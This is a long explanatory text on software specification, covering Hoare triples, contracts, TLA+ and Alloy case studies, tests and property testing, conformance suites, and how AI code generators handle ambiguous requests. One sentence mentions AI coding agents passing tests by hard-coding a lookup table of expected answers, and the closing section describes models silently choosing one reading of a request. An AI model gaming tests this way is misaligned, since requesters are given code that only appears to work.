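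If no sequentially consistent run of a program contains a data race, Java guarantees that the program behaves as though its memory were sequentially consistent. Marking `x` and `y` as `volatile` removes the example's data races, so `a` and `b` can't both be 1. Most programmers can rely on this guarantee without studying the rest of the model, which limits what programs with data races may do.

The new model is far clearer, but Sewell and colleagues mention later work showing that it doesn't permit all the common compiler optimisations its designers meant to allow. Even a program without data races can have a race condition. The log with separate `contains` and `record` procedures has no data race, because a lock protects every access, but the company can still email a customer twice.

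### Sending an email once

The `claim` procedure stops servers A and B from sending the same reminder, but a crash can still cause trouble. The mail service and the log are separate systems, and the program can't change both in one atomic step. It has to choose an order:

| Order of steps | State after a crash between them | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| send, then record | the email has gone, but the log has no record | the program sends a duplicate |
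| record, then send | the log has a record, but no email has gone | the program skips the customer |

With the first order, the customer gets the email at least once, provided the program keeps trying, and with the second, at most once. A lock doesn't help, because it keeps other processes out but doesn't finish the work of one that has crashed.

"Do not email anyone twice" seems to require recording each email before sending it, as `claim` does. How much a missed email matters depends on what "twice" means. If the limit is one email a day, a customer who doesn't receive Tuesday's reminder gets one on Wednesday. If the limit is one email per invoice, the customer never gets a reminder about that invoice. A manager who cares more about getting paid than about annoying customers might prefer an occasional duplicate.

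The program can also record "started" before sending the email and "sent" afterwards. If it finds only "started" after a restart, the email may or may not have gone out. An employee can then check with the mail service, which is practical if crashes are rare.

A slow reply is enough to cause a duplicate, even without a crash. *Duplicate Messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) describes a synchronisation problem in SMTP, the standard protocol for passing email between computers, that can cause one message to be delivered several times. *Strange duplicate mail* (James Miller, 2003) reports a likely case, in which a mail server was taking 60 to 70 seconds to confirm each message. Miller suspected that some senders gave up before the confirmation arrived and later resent the message, although the server already had it.

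An idempotency key lets the receiver detect a repeated request. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The program attaches a key such as `reminder-invoice-12` to its request. If the mail service has already accepted a request with that key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't send another email. The program can then send first, record afterwards and retry whenever it has no record that the request succeeded. Servers A and B can both submit the same reminder, because the service will accept only one.

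This works only if the program uses the same key every time it retries. If the key is random, the program has to save it before the first attempt. If it builds the key from the data, the manager again has to decide what "twice" means, because each reading needs a different key:

| Reading | Key |
|---|---|
| once a day | customer and date |
| once per invoice | invoice |
| once ever | customer |

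The mail service must check the key and accept the email in one atomic step, or two simultaneous requests could both get through. It must save the key and the email together, so that a crash can't preserve one without the other, and keep each key for as long as the program might retry. If the service deletes keys after 24 hours and the program is down for two days, its next retry can send a duplicate email. The service's documentation should specify what happens if a request reuses a key with different text.

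Even then, the guarantee covers only the step from the program to the mail service. The service still has to pass the email to the customer's mail server, usually by SMTP, where a lost confirmation can lead to a second copy. The manager can reasonably require this much:

> The reminder system shall use the same idempotency key for every attempt to send a given reminder. If it does not know whether the mail service accepted a reminder, it shall submit the reminder again with that key.

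## Preconditions, postconditions and specification languages

The `claim` procedure in the previous section takes an invoice and returns true or false. A faulty version that always returns true has the same type, so a type checker accepts it, and servers A and B can again email the same customer twice. To exclude that version, the programmer has to state what must be true before the procedure runs and what the procedure guarantees when it finishes.

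### The Hoare triple

In 1969, Hoare proposed writing such statements as $P\,\{Q\}\,R$. According to a summary of the paper from Queen's University, this means that if the assertion $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, the assertion $R$ will be true when it finishes. $P$ is the precondition and $R$ is the postcondition. For a program that adds 1 to $x$, one such triple is

$$x \le 9\ \ \{x := x + 1\}\ \ x \le 10.$$

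Hoare's rule for assignments gives the precondition mechanically, by replacing $x$ in the postcondition with the expression the program assigns to it, $x + 1$. The postcondition $x \le 10$ becomes $x + 1 \le 10$, or $x \le 9$. With similar rules for other statements, a person can work backwards through a longer program from the desired result to the conditions that result needs.

The triple requires nothing if its precondition is false, so any result is acceptable when $x$ starts at 50. It doesn't require the program to finish either, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple. It also assumes that no other process changes $x$ while the program runs.

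### What "sort the list" means

Suppose a requester wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. If $b$ is the output, an obvious postcondition is that $b$ is in ascending order:

$$\forall i,j:\quad i < j \Rightarrow b_i \le b_j.$$

A program that always returns the empty list satisfies a postcondition that requires only sorted output, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. Pucella (2009), in *Interfaces and Specifications*, gives another such program, which returns only the first entry. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives a third, which overwrites the list with the numbers from 1 to $n$.

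| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | Ascending? | Permutation of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns the empty list | [] | yes | no |
| returns the first entry | [3] | yes | no |
| writes 1 to $n$ | [1, 2, 3] | yes | no |
| sorts and drops repeats | [1, 3] | yes | no |
| sorts | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same entries, each occurring the same number of times. Requiring only the same values would still allow the program that drops repeats. Pucella's test for a permutation goes through one list and, for each entry, crosses out a matching entry in the other. The lists are permutations of each other if every entry has a match and nothing is left over.

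For numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output, although the programmer can still choose any sorting method. Records can have several valid orders when some share the same sort value. Suppose a company sorts three invoices by amount, starting in the order Abad (50 euros), Chen (20 euros), Ruiz (50 euros). Chen must come first, but Abad and Ruiz can follow in either order. The postcondition in the University of Texas's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* explicitly allows both orders.

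A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, so Abad stays ahead of Ruiz. This matters if the list was already sorted by due date and the company wants the older of two equal debts first. A requester who relies on this order has to add, "If two records have equal keys, the one that came first in the input shall come first in the output."

The Texas specification also uses a condition called `ComesBefore` and leaves its definition to someone else. Its meaning is clear for numbers but may not be for names, so the specification can still be ambiguous even though it is written as a formula. A dictionary puts "abad" before "Zubiri", but many programs put "Zubiri" first because they compare character codes, in which every capital letter comes before every small one.

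### Contracts

In Eiffel, a programming language Meyer designed, programmers write preconditions and postconditions into the code. *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, part of the language's documentation, describes the precondition as an obligation of the client (the code that calls a procedure) and the postcondition as the client's benefit.

*Design by Contract and Assertions* describes a procedure that sets the seconds on a clock. Without a contract, the procedure's author may assume that callers never supply an invalid value such as 3574, while the callers' authors assume that the procedure checks for one. The precondition `0 <= s and s <= 59` makes the caller responsible for supplying a valid value.

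A contract for `claim` could look like this:

```
claim (i: INVOICE): BOOLEAN
    require
        overdue: i.is_overdue
    do
        ...
    ensure
        recorded: emailed.has (i)
        first_time_only: Result = not (old emailed.has (i))
    end
```

The precondition follows `require` and the postcondition follows `ensure`. `Result` is the procedure's return value, and `old` refers to the state before the call. A version of `claim` that always returns true now breaks the contract the second time a server calls it for the same invoice.

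However, a version that deletes every other invoice from `emailed` satisfies the contract, and customers may then get second emails about those invoices. van Lamsweerde, in *Formal Specification*, mentions the need to specify separately that "nothing else changes". One equation is enough here, if a prime marks the state after the procedure has run:

$$\text{emailed}' = \text{emailed} \cup \{i\}.$$

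### What each language is for

A contract covers one procedure at a time. Other languages describe whole systems, and each suits a different kind of question:

| Language | What it describes | A question about the reminder program |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | what a procedure needs and guarantees | Does `claim` return true only once per invoice? |
| Z, VDM | the states of a system and how operations change them | What happens to the log when someone deletes an invoice? |
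| Alloy | structures that satisfy a set of rules | Can one invoice belong to two customers? |
| TLA+ | behaviour over time, in every order of steps | Can a crash lead to a second email? |
| Dafny, Lean | programs with proofs that a computer checks | Is the list of reminders correct for every possible input? |

Hall (1990), in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, gives a readable example of Z from a set of software tools that the company Praxis built. The system stores documents and the tasks that produced them. A function called `outputTask` links each document to one task, and two equations restrict it:

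```
dom outputTask = documents
ran outputTask = tasks
```

The first equation means that every document has a task, and the second that every task has at least one document. Suppose task T1 produced documents D1 and D2, and task T2 produced only D3. T1 may have two documents because a formal specification allows whatever it doesn't forbid. If a user deletes D3, the second equation requires T2 to disappear too. Hall thinks an informal specification would probably have left this decision to the programmer.

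Van Lamsweerde points out that languages such as Z describe the state at one moment and can't refer directly to the past. A ban on emailing anyone twice depends on the past, so its Z version needs a variable such as `emailed` to record who has already been emailed.

TLA+ describes the sequences of steps that a system may take. A safety property specifies what must never happen, such as an invoice getting two emails. A liveness property specifies what must eventually happen, such as every overdue invoice getting an email. A program that never sends email satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. A model checker tries every order of steps in a small version of the system and, if a property fails, shows the steps that led to the failure. For a reminder program that can crash between sending an email and recording that it was sent, the checker would find a duplicate email if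 the program sends first, or a missing email if it records first.

With Dafny or Lean, a programmer can prove that the code itself meets its specification. Engineers did this on a large scale in the 1990s with another language, B, for the control software of a driverless metro line in Paris. Van Lamsweerde reports about 100,000 lines of B and 87,000 lines of program code. Proofs connected the abstract models to the detailed ones, and a tool generated the code from the detailed models. Conventional testing afterwards found no errors.

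### Zave's analysis of Chord

Chord is a method for spreading data over many computers without a central one. The computers, called members, form a ring ordered by their identifying numbers. Each member has a pointer to its successor, the next member in the ring, and at least one backup pointer to a member further on. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord advertised the method's "provable correctness" and won an award in 2011 for lasting influence.

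In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave translated the Chord protocol into about 100 lines of Alloy and checked seven properties based on those its designers had claimed. She had to interpret several of the claims before she could check them. One was that a path connects any two members, which is false under the obvious reading whenever a computer has joined but isn't yet part of the ring. Another was often false, trivially true or a repeat of an earlier property, depending on how she read it.

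None of the seven properties always held for the 2001 version, and no published version was correct. One failure starts with only two members, 25 and 60. The backup pointer leads to the successor's successor, which in a ring of two is the member itself:

| Stage | Member 25: successor, backup | Member 60: successor, backup |
|---|---|---|
| ring of two | 60, 25 | 25, 60 |
| 31 and 19 join | 31, 25 | 19, 60 |
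| 31 and 19 fail | 25 | 60 |

Members refresh their backup pointers from time to time, but here the new members fail before that happens. Members 25 and 60 switch to their outdated backups, and each ends up pointing to itself. This splits the network into two rings, which the protocol can't rejoin.

Alloy's analyzer checks only small cases, here networks of five to eight members. It can prove a design wrong by finding one failure, but it can't prove a design right. A reviewer of Zave's paper noted that working systems may have other ways to deal with a broken ring, so the practical damage is unclear.

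Zave's *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015) changes some of Chord's operations and adds a condition. If each member keeps a list of $r$ successors, the network must start with at least $r + 1$ members and always keep a stable base of that size. The original design starts with one member. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016) gives a proof for networks of any size.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Zave's result led an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to try Alloy. He then moved to TLA+ because Alloy couldn't easily represent the complicated data in Amazon's systems. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems and found it valuable on all of them.

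The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012. The engineer who designed its protection against failures had written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He had also tested the system with lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed. After a particular combination of failures and recoveries, the database could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence of events that led to the loss had 35 steps.

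In another case, the model checker took seconds to find a bug that a team had discovered only after months of testing. It then showed that the team's reviewed fix didn't work. Specifying a third algorithm revealed several important ambiguities in the documentation, but no bugs.

These reports come from engineers who promoted TLA+ within the company, and nobody built the same systems without it for comparison. The reports therefore don't establish how much time or money TLA+ saves. But a 35-step sequence that loses data is strong evidence of a design error, even though the engineers who reported it favored the tool.

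Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks. But Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), report that as more teams tried TLA+, many engineers struggled with it, apparently because it resembles mathematics more than ordinary programming. AWS now also uses P, a language that describes a system as components exchanging messages. TLA+ remains in use, and Amazon Web Services (2023) counted more than 100 models in the company's code.

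A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. When coworkers asked how they could know that a program matched its TLA+ specification, Newcombe and colleagues said they didn't know. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has compared records from running systems with their specifications in P, but it can detect a mismatch only in something the system has done. For Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what, AWS proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, then tested the production version, written in Rust, against it.

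### When the formula is exact but wrong

The engineer who specified DynamoDB's design had created it himself, so he knew what it was meant to do. In many projects, one person knows what the program should do and another writes the formal specification. Kamsties and colleagues warn that the second person can misread an ambiguous requirement without noticing and turn it into an "unambiguously wrong" formal one. The client's experts often can't read the formal version well enough to catch the mistake.

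Suppose the manager wants overdue customers to get a reminder every morning, but never two on the same morning. The programmer takes "twice" to mean twice about the same invoice. If $e(i)$ is the number of emails about invoice $i$, the specification becomes

$$\forall i:\quad e(i) \le 1.$$

If a specification allows only one reminder per customer, a model checker can confirm that the design obeys this rule, and a proof can show that the code does too. Customers who ignore the first reminder will still never get another, even though the manager wanted them to.

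Defenders of formal methods reply that writing formulas exposes such questions. Hall says it is "hard to fudge a decision" in a formal specification. In the Praxis project, an early draft allowed several versions of a document but only one of each task. The team couldn't express this formally, and realised that it needed versions of tasks too. Hall worked for a company that used formal methods commercially, but others report similar experiences.

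*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples from communication protocols. One is SIP, which sets up internet calls. Its documents explain many situations with charts that show every message arriving instantly, so two messages can never cross. An official document that took many years to produce listed seven race conditions. A formal model made it straightforward to find the same seven and 42 more. In another project, researchers spent several person-months understanding how a phone and its network agree on a secret key in the 5G standard, and much less time writing the model. They then found a flaw that could have led to one customer being charged for another's usage.

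This evidence strongly supports the reply for omissions, contradictions and unexpected combinations of events, because in those cases the formula can't be finished or a check fails. It is weaker for double meanings, because a programmer who sees only one meaning of "twice" can write $e(i) \le 1$ without hesitating, and no check will fail. Kamsties and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately looking for double meanings while writing the formulas, since each formula requires a choice that people often make unconsciously. If the programmer still chooses wrongly, the manager needs another way to find out.

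Hall therefore considers a plain-language paraphrase essential, and also recommends showing users what the specification implies. A manager may not understand the formula but will probably object to "A customer who ignores a reminder will never get another about that invoice." The manager needs the same check if an AI model writes the formulas, because ambiguous source text is still one of the main difficulties, according to Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan's *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*.

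Internet engineers still mostly write protocols in prose, which Basin and colleagues attribute partly to the need for agreement and for flexibility between competing companies. A formal specification can also leave a choice open, and does so explicitly, so flexibility is a poor reason to avoid one. The need for agreement is a better reason, because people have to be able to read a specification before they can agree to it.

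### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a program. Hall points out that the real program also depends on the programming language, the operating system and the hardware, any of which may behave differently from the model. The model may also omit something that matters. Basin and colleagues mention a verified version of TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, whose formal model didn't account for attacks that deduce secrets from how long a computer takes to respond.

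A system can fail without breaking any rule in its specification. If a server slows down for a moment, its clients may stop waiting and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, and it may not recover until someone reduces the load. Brooker and Desai list such failures among the main causes of outages in cloud services. Safety and liveness properties don't describe them well, so AWS increasingly studies them with simulations.

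Finally, somebody has to connect the symbols with things in the world. Van Lamsweerde argues that a formal specification is meaningless without a precise explanation of what each term stands for, and that this explanation must be informal. If it were formal, its own terms would need explaining, and so on without end. Le Charlier and Flener (1998), in *Specifications are necessarily informal*, define a specification as the link between a program and its purpose, and conclude that it can't be written in a strictly formal language. That conclusion depends on their definition, since most people would call Hall's Z text a specification. But Hall still needed English to explain `TASK` and `DOC`, which his formulas left undefined.

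The contract for `claim` has this problem with the name `emailed`. The procedure adds an invoice to `emailed` before the program sends anything, so after a crash the set may include an invoice whose customer has received no email. The contract still holds. An accountant who uses the set to count reminders will get the wrong number, unless a comment beside it explains:

> An invoice is in `emailed` if a server has claimed the task of sending its reminder, whether or not the email has gone out.

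## Tests as specifications

A manager who can't read $e(i) \le 1$ can still tell the programmer how many emails a particular customer should get. The programmer can turn that number into a test, which pairs an input with the output the program must give. Hillel Wayne, in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, calls collections of tests the most common kind of formal specification. Each test excludes every program that gives a different output for that input, so a collection of tests defines a set of acceptable programs, those that pass every test.

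### An example that separates the readings

An example helps only if the readings give different results on it. Take a customer whose reminders go out at nine, and count the emails that each reading of "twice" allows:

| Example | Once a day | Once per invoice | Once ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| one invoice, overdue from Monday, paid on Monday at noon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one invoice, overdue from Monday, paid on Tuesday at noon | 2 | 1 | 1 |
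| two invoices, overdue from Monday and Tuesday, both paid on Tuesday at noon | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| two invoices, overdue from Monday and Wednesday, both paid on Wednesday at noon | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first example is no use here, just as a list without repeats is no use for testing a program that removes duplicates. The second and third each give the same number for two of the readings. The fourth gives a different number for each of the three readings, so the programmer needs to ask only how many emails this customer should get.

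The programmer can find such an example by working out what the program would count under each reading. Here it would count days, invoices or customers, so the example needs a different number of each. The fourth example has three days, two invoices and one customer.

An example with a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of readings. Separating all twelve readings of the original request takes at least four such examples, because three have only $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of answers. An example whose answer is a number or a time can separate more readings at once.

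The programmer still has to think of the readings first. If the manager answers "two", that answer also fits a rule the programmer may not have considered, such as one email every two days. If the payment moved to Friday at noon, that rule would give three emails, while one email per invoice would still give two.

### What ten tests leave open

A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255. There are $256^{256}$ functions from bytes to bytes, a number with 617 digits. A test fixes the output for one input, so ten tests on different inputs leave

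$$256^{256-10} = 256^{246}$$

functions. The tests have excluded all but about one function in $10^{24}$, but the number left still has 593 digits.

Suppose the ten tests require 2 for an input of 1, 4 for 2, and so on up to 20 for 10. Nearly everyone will conclude that the program should double its input. The tests also allow a program that doubles the numbers 1 to 10 but returns 7 for any other byte, or one that looks up the ten answers in a table, a trick that AI coding agents sometimes use. Readers dismiss these programs because they expect a simple rule.

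That expectation doesn't help when several simple rules fit. Twice 200 is 400, which is too large for a byte. Many programs would subtract 256 and return 144, while others would return the maximum, 255. Both rules match ordinary doubling for inputs up to 127, so none of the ten tests distinguishes them. An eleventh test with the input 200 would be more useful than ten more with small numbers because it would show which rule the program follows.

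### From test-first programming to Cucumber

Programmers often write tests after the code. It is then tempting to run the program, see what it returns and record that as the right answer. In the late 1990s, the American programmer Kent Beck popularized the opposite order as part of a method called Extreme Programming. The programmer writes a small test and watches it fail, writes just enough code to pass it, and then tidies the code while checking that the tests still pass. A first test for the `claim` procedure could be:

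```
log = new SentLog
expect log.claim(12) = true
expect log.claim(12) = false
```

The expected answers now come from the programmer's idea of the task rather than from the finished code. But a programmer who has misunderstood "twice" will put the same misunderstanding into both the test and the code, and the test will pass.

Ward Cunningham's FIT, released in 2002, was meant to get the expected answers from the customer instead. The customer writes examples as tables in an ordinary document, and a programmer writes code that connects the columns to the program. FIT runs each row and colours an expected answer green if the program's output matches it and red if it doesn't. The manager could put the four examples above in such a table, with a single column for the right number of emails.

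Dan North, another programmer, had noticed that people learning test-first programming didn't know what to test or what to call their tests. He suggested that they describe the program's behaviour, and called this behaviour-driven development. With the analyst Chris Matts he developed a template in which "Given" introduces the situation, "When" an event and "Then" the required result. Cucumber, which Aslak Hellesøy released in 2008, runs scenarios in this form:

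```
Scenario: Two invoices become overdue in one week
  Given invoice 12 is overdue from Monday
  And invoice 15 is overdue from Wednesday
  When the customer pays both invoices on Wednesday at noon
  Then the customer has received 2 reminders
```

A programmer writes code for each kind of line, and Cucumber runs that code when the wording matches, without interpreting the English. The code for "is overdue" might change the live invoice records or the nightly copy. This choice affects what the test checks, but the manager won't see it in the scenario.

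People disagree about whether non-programmers ever wrote such texts. Wayne considers Cucumber a failed attempt to get them to do so. James Shore, who had worked on FIT, reported in 2010 that customers hardly ever wrote the examples. Testers and programmers wrote them instead, and then had an extra layer of text to maintain. Hellesøy and other defenders of the method reply that its main benefit is getting people to discuss examples before anyone writes code.

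Both sides argue mostly from experience, and both could be right. A manager who would never write a scenario can still answer "two" when a programmer describes the customer with two invoices. But if nobody outside the programming team reads the scenarios, the team might as well write ordinary tests.

### Experiments on writing the test first

In an early experiment with professionals, George and Williams (2003) had 24 programmers work in pairs on a small program. The pairs who wrote tests before code passed 18% more of the experimenters' tests but took 16% longer. However, most of the other pairs didn't write the tests they were supposed to add at the end, so the experiment partly compared testing with not testing.

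Nagappan and colleagues (2008) studied four teams at Microsoft and IBM that wrote tests before code. Their products had 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size than similar products by teams that hadn't, and managers estimated that writing tests first added 15% to 35% to the initial development time. The teams also differed in other ways, so writing tests first may not explain the whole reduction in defects.

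Controlled experiments in companies were rare. *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018) lists only one, which couldn't measure an effect on quality because every participant in both groups got the maximum score.

A fairer comparison is with programmers who also work in small steps but write each test just after the code. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020) combines twelve experiments of this kind, in universities and companies. People new to test-first programming produced slightly better code when they wrote the tests afterwards. Fucci and colleagues (2017) analysed the work of 39 professionals and found that short, even steps were associated with better results, while the order of test and code made no important difference. These results suggest that much of the benefit in the earlier studies came from having tests and working in small steps.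 Programmers with years of test-first practice might do better than the beginners.

The experiments don't establish whether writing a test first helps anyone notice an ambiguity. Researchers usually measure quality with tests of their own, as in *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018), which uses the formula

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{all tests}} \times 100.$$

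A participant who passes 45 of 60 tests scores 75%. If some of the 15 failed tests depend on a different plausible reading of the task, the participant loses points because the instructions were ambiguous.

### Properties instead of examples

In 2000, Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, a testing tool for Haskell. The programmer writes a property instead of listing examples. A property is a rule that must hold for every input of a given kind. QuickCheck generates random inputs, 100 by default, and looks for one that breaks the rule.

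Suppose the reminder program saves a list of customers' names as one line of text. The function `join` puts commas between the names, and `split` cuts the text at each comma to recover the list. For every non-empty list $L$ of names, the round trip should change nothing:

$$\text{split}(\text{join}(L)) = L.$$

The rule excludes the empty list because `join` returns an empty text for both the empty list and a list with one empty name, so `split` can't recover both.

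A random input that breaks the rule is often long and full of irrelevant detail. Later versions of QuickCheck therefore shrink it, by removing pieces for as long as the rule still fails. The exact order varies, but it could go like this:

| List | After `join` | After `split` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `["Ruiz", "q,7", ""]` | `Ruiz,q,7,` | `["Ruiz", "q", "7", ""]` | fails |
| `["q,7", ""]` | `q,7,` | `["q", "7", ""]` | fails, keep this list |
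| `[""]` | empty text | `[""]` | passes, go back |
| `["q,7"]` | `q,7` | `["q", "7"]` | fails, keep this list |
| `[",7"]` | `,7` | `["", "7"]` | fails, keep this list |
| `["7"]` | `7` | `["7"]` | passes, go back |
| `[","]` | `,` | `["", ""]` | fails, keep this list |

Removing the last comma gives `[""]`, which passes, so the tool reports `[","]`. The programmer can now see that commas inside names cause the trouble. A company called "Ruiz, Chen and Partners" would turn into two customers. The programmer can forbid such names or mark their commas, and should probably ask the manager before forbidding them.

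A property can exclude many more functions than a few examples can. If some second function can undo a function from bytes to bytes, the first can't send two different bytes to the same result. Only $256!$ functions meet this condition. That number has 507 digits, while the number of functions left by the ten examples has 593. A tool can check all 256 bytes, but it can only sample the possible lists of names, so it may miss a rare failure there.

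The round trip also doesn't determine what the saved text looks like. If `join` writes every name backwards and `split` reverses it again, the property still holds. An example requiring `join(["Abad", "Chen"])` to give `Abad,Chen` rules this out. Programmers therefore often use both examples and properties. NASA JPL's *Test Suites* describes a YAML library that its developers test on all 132 examples in the YAML standard and also on random inputs.

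### Who decides whether an output is right

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. The oracle problem is that a reliable one may be unavailable or take too much work to use. The manager knows how many emails one customer should get, but nobody wants to work out the right list by hand for 40,000 customers. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs without a practical oracle non-testable, and suggested comparing their output with that of a second program written separately for the same task.

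In *writing a js engine using claude code*, Grunert (2026) describes having Anthropic's coding agent build a JavaScript engine, a program that runs JavaScript. Existing engines could supply the expected results for extra tests.

Ladybird (2026), a project building a new web browser, used its own older code as the oracle. AI agents, under human direction, translated part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Both versions turn JavaScript into simpler instructions called bytecode, and they produced byte-for-byte identical output on 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of the project's own. JavaScript doesn't require identical bytecode, because different bytecode can produce the same behaviour. The strict comparison makes sense for a translation, since any difference may indicate a mistake, but the new code will also reproduce any mistakes in the old code.

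A tester who has no second program to compare against can compare two runs of the same program. For instance, paying an invoice earlier must not cause a customer to get more reminders. Because this rule holds under all twelve readings of the manager's request, the programmer can test it before the manager has chosen one, but the test can't help the manager choose.

A test suite can go wrong in two opposite ways. Let $A$ be the set of programs that the requester would accept and $T$ the set that pass the tests. The suite is too loose if

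$$T \not\subseteq A,$$

because some wrong program passes, and too tight if

$$A \not\subseteq T,$$

because it rejects some program that the requester would have been happy with. The same suite can have both faults. Suppose the only test of the reminder program gives it one overdue customer and compares the whole email with a stored copy. A program that emails this customer again every ten minutes may pass, while one that writes "Good morning" instead of "Hello" fails.

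A test suite is too strict when it requires a detail that merely happened to be true of one program. If a requester wants any position of the value 7 in [7, 3, 7], a test that expects the first position rejects a correct program that returns the third. The test should check that the list has a 7 at the returned position. Similarly, *json test suite*, a set of tests for a YAML library, reads a text, writes the data out again, reads the result and compares the data from the two readings. It doesn't compare the two texts, because they can differ in spacing and still contain the same data.

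### Conformance suites

The largest test suites accompany standards that many companies implement separately. *Test262*, the suite from JavaScript's standards committee, TC39, had more than 50,000 files in May 2025. The committee wants tests for every observable behaviour in the standard but doesn't consider the coverage complete. A new feature can't enter the standard until it has tests.

Writing tests early also improves the standard's text. In 2018, developers wrote 12,278 tests for features not yet in the standard, and Thompson (2019), in *Test262 Helps Advance JavaScript Proposals to Standardization*, reports that this uncovered design problems in the text. A test author has to write down one exact result, which is impossible if the standard doesn't determine it. Tests also help when a standard changes. After the committee renamed `Atomics.wake` to `Atomics.notify` because people might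 confuse "wake" with "wait", the test developers updated the suite, and the failing tests alerted the teams behind all four browser engines to the new name.

Grunert's engine passed 97.4% of the 45,087 tests chosen for it and failed the other 1,192. An older TC39 page warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an engine follows the standard, and that some of the tests may be invalid.

The web platform, the collection of standards that browsers implement, has an even larger suite. Ladybird (2025) counted 1,972,556 passes for its browser. Since 2022, browser makers have run a project called Interop, in which they choose some features each year and work to make their browsers handle them the same way. At the start of 2025, 29% of the tests selected for that year passed in every browser, according to WebKit's *Interop 2025*. By the end of the year, 97% passed in the experimental versions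 of every browser.

The project then moved on to new features. On 3 September 2026, web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* gave scores of 98 for Chrome and Edge, 96 for Firefox and 92 for Safari, again for experimental versions. These averages can hide large differences between browsers on a single feature. Bytes' *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard* reported earlier in the year that Chrome and Edge passed about 94% of the tests for an extended version of `attr()`, a function for styling pages, while the other browsers passed about 11%. Browsers may also differ more on features that the project hasn't selected.

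Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* reports that, for two of the features in the 2025 project, browsers could score well on the tests and still behave differently. Some tests were missing, and some existing tests contradicted the standard, usually because someone had written them to match one browser. Mozilla's developers reported these problems to the groups that write the standards, which made the text less ambiguous and improved the tests.

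A good test score doesn't guarantee that people can use a browser either. After a year of heavy work on test suites, Ladybird (2026) made getting real websites working the daily priority.

YAML's official suite is much smaller. A typical case in *YAML Test Suite* pairs a piece of YAML with the same data in JSON, a simpler format, so a developer can check how a program interprets the YAML without interpreting the standard. Most programs that read YAML don't fully follow the standard, but *Yamlrw Test Results* shows one program passing all 402 of the suite's cases.

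Some developers depart from the standard deliberately and write tests to match. A YAML file consists largely of keys and values, such as `name: Abad`. *YAMLParserTest*, a test file from the compiler project LLVM, includes this input, whose key runs over two lines:

```
a
b: c
```

A comment in the file acknowledges that the standard forbids such keys and that the comment's author could find no other program that accepts this one. LLVM's test still requires the program to accept the key, so a program that follows the standard here would fail the test.

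## What AI code generators do with an ambiguous request

A language model usually answers a request for code with a single program. Given the manager's request for reminder emails, it might write one that uses the company's clock, reads the live invoice records and sends one email per invoice. It has then chosen one of the twelve readings, even if its answer never mentions the other eleven. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a blog post from the makers of a coding tool, calls such choices "undisclosed decisions". In its example, "remove the record" of a property could mean erasing the record, or hiding it from users and keeping it for audits.

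Running a generated program seldom reveals which reading of the request it follows. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write programs from deliberately ambiguous versions of 164 small Python tasks. Of these programs, 99% ran without crashing, but only 34.8% passed the tests.

### Why asking again may not help

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second run can produce a different program. If a request is ambiguous, one might expect the programs from several runs to disagree. Several research tools rely on this expectation, as did the repeated translations of the haemodialysis requirements.

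Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that programs generated from an ambiguous request often agree on the same wrong reading. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "ten", the answer could be 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, but the task's tests expect the largest whole number.

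More runs would not have exposed the problem. If $k$ programs in a row behave alike, one can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that the next will behave differently with probability at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For 95% confidence and a probability of at most 10%, this takes 29 programs. Even then, the result describes only what the model tends to write, not what the requester wanted.

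Richter and Papadakis counted how often models consistently produced the same wrong behaviour on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It happened on 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, and on more than half of the tasks in some deliberately unclear versions. The count includes consistent failures of every cause, and many of those on LiveCodeBench are probably ordinary mistakes, because its contest problems are difficult. The rise on the unclear versions is better evidence that models settle on one reading of an unclear task.

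### How much ambiguity lowers test scores

Yang and colleagues built Orchid to measure how much ambiguity lowers the accuracy of AI code generators. They took 1,304 Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval and BigCodeBench and had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in four ways. One version has a lexical ambiguity, one a syntactic ambiguity and one a semantic ambiguity, and the fourth leaves out a detail. People checked the rewrites of 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours. Six models then wrote five programs for each wording, and a program counted as correct if it passed the original task's tests.

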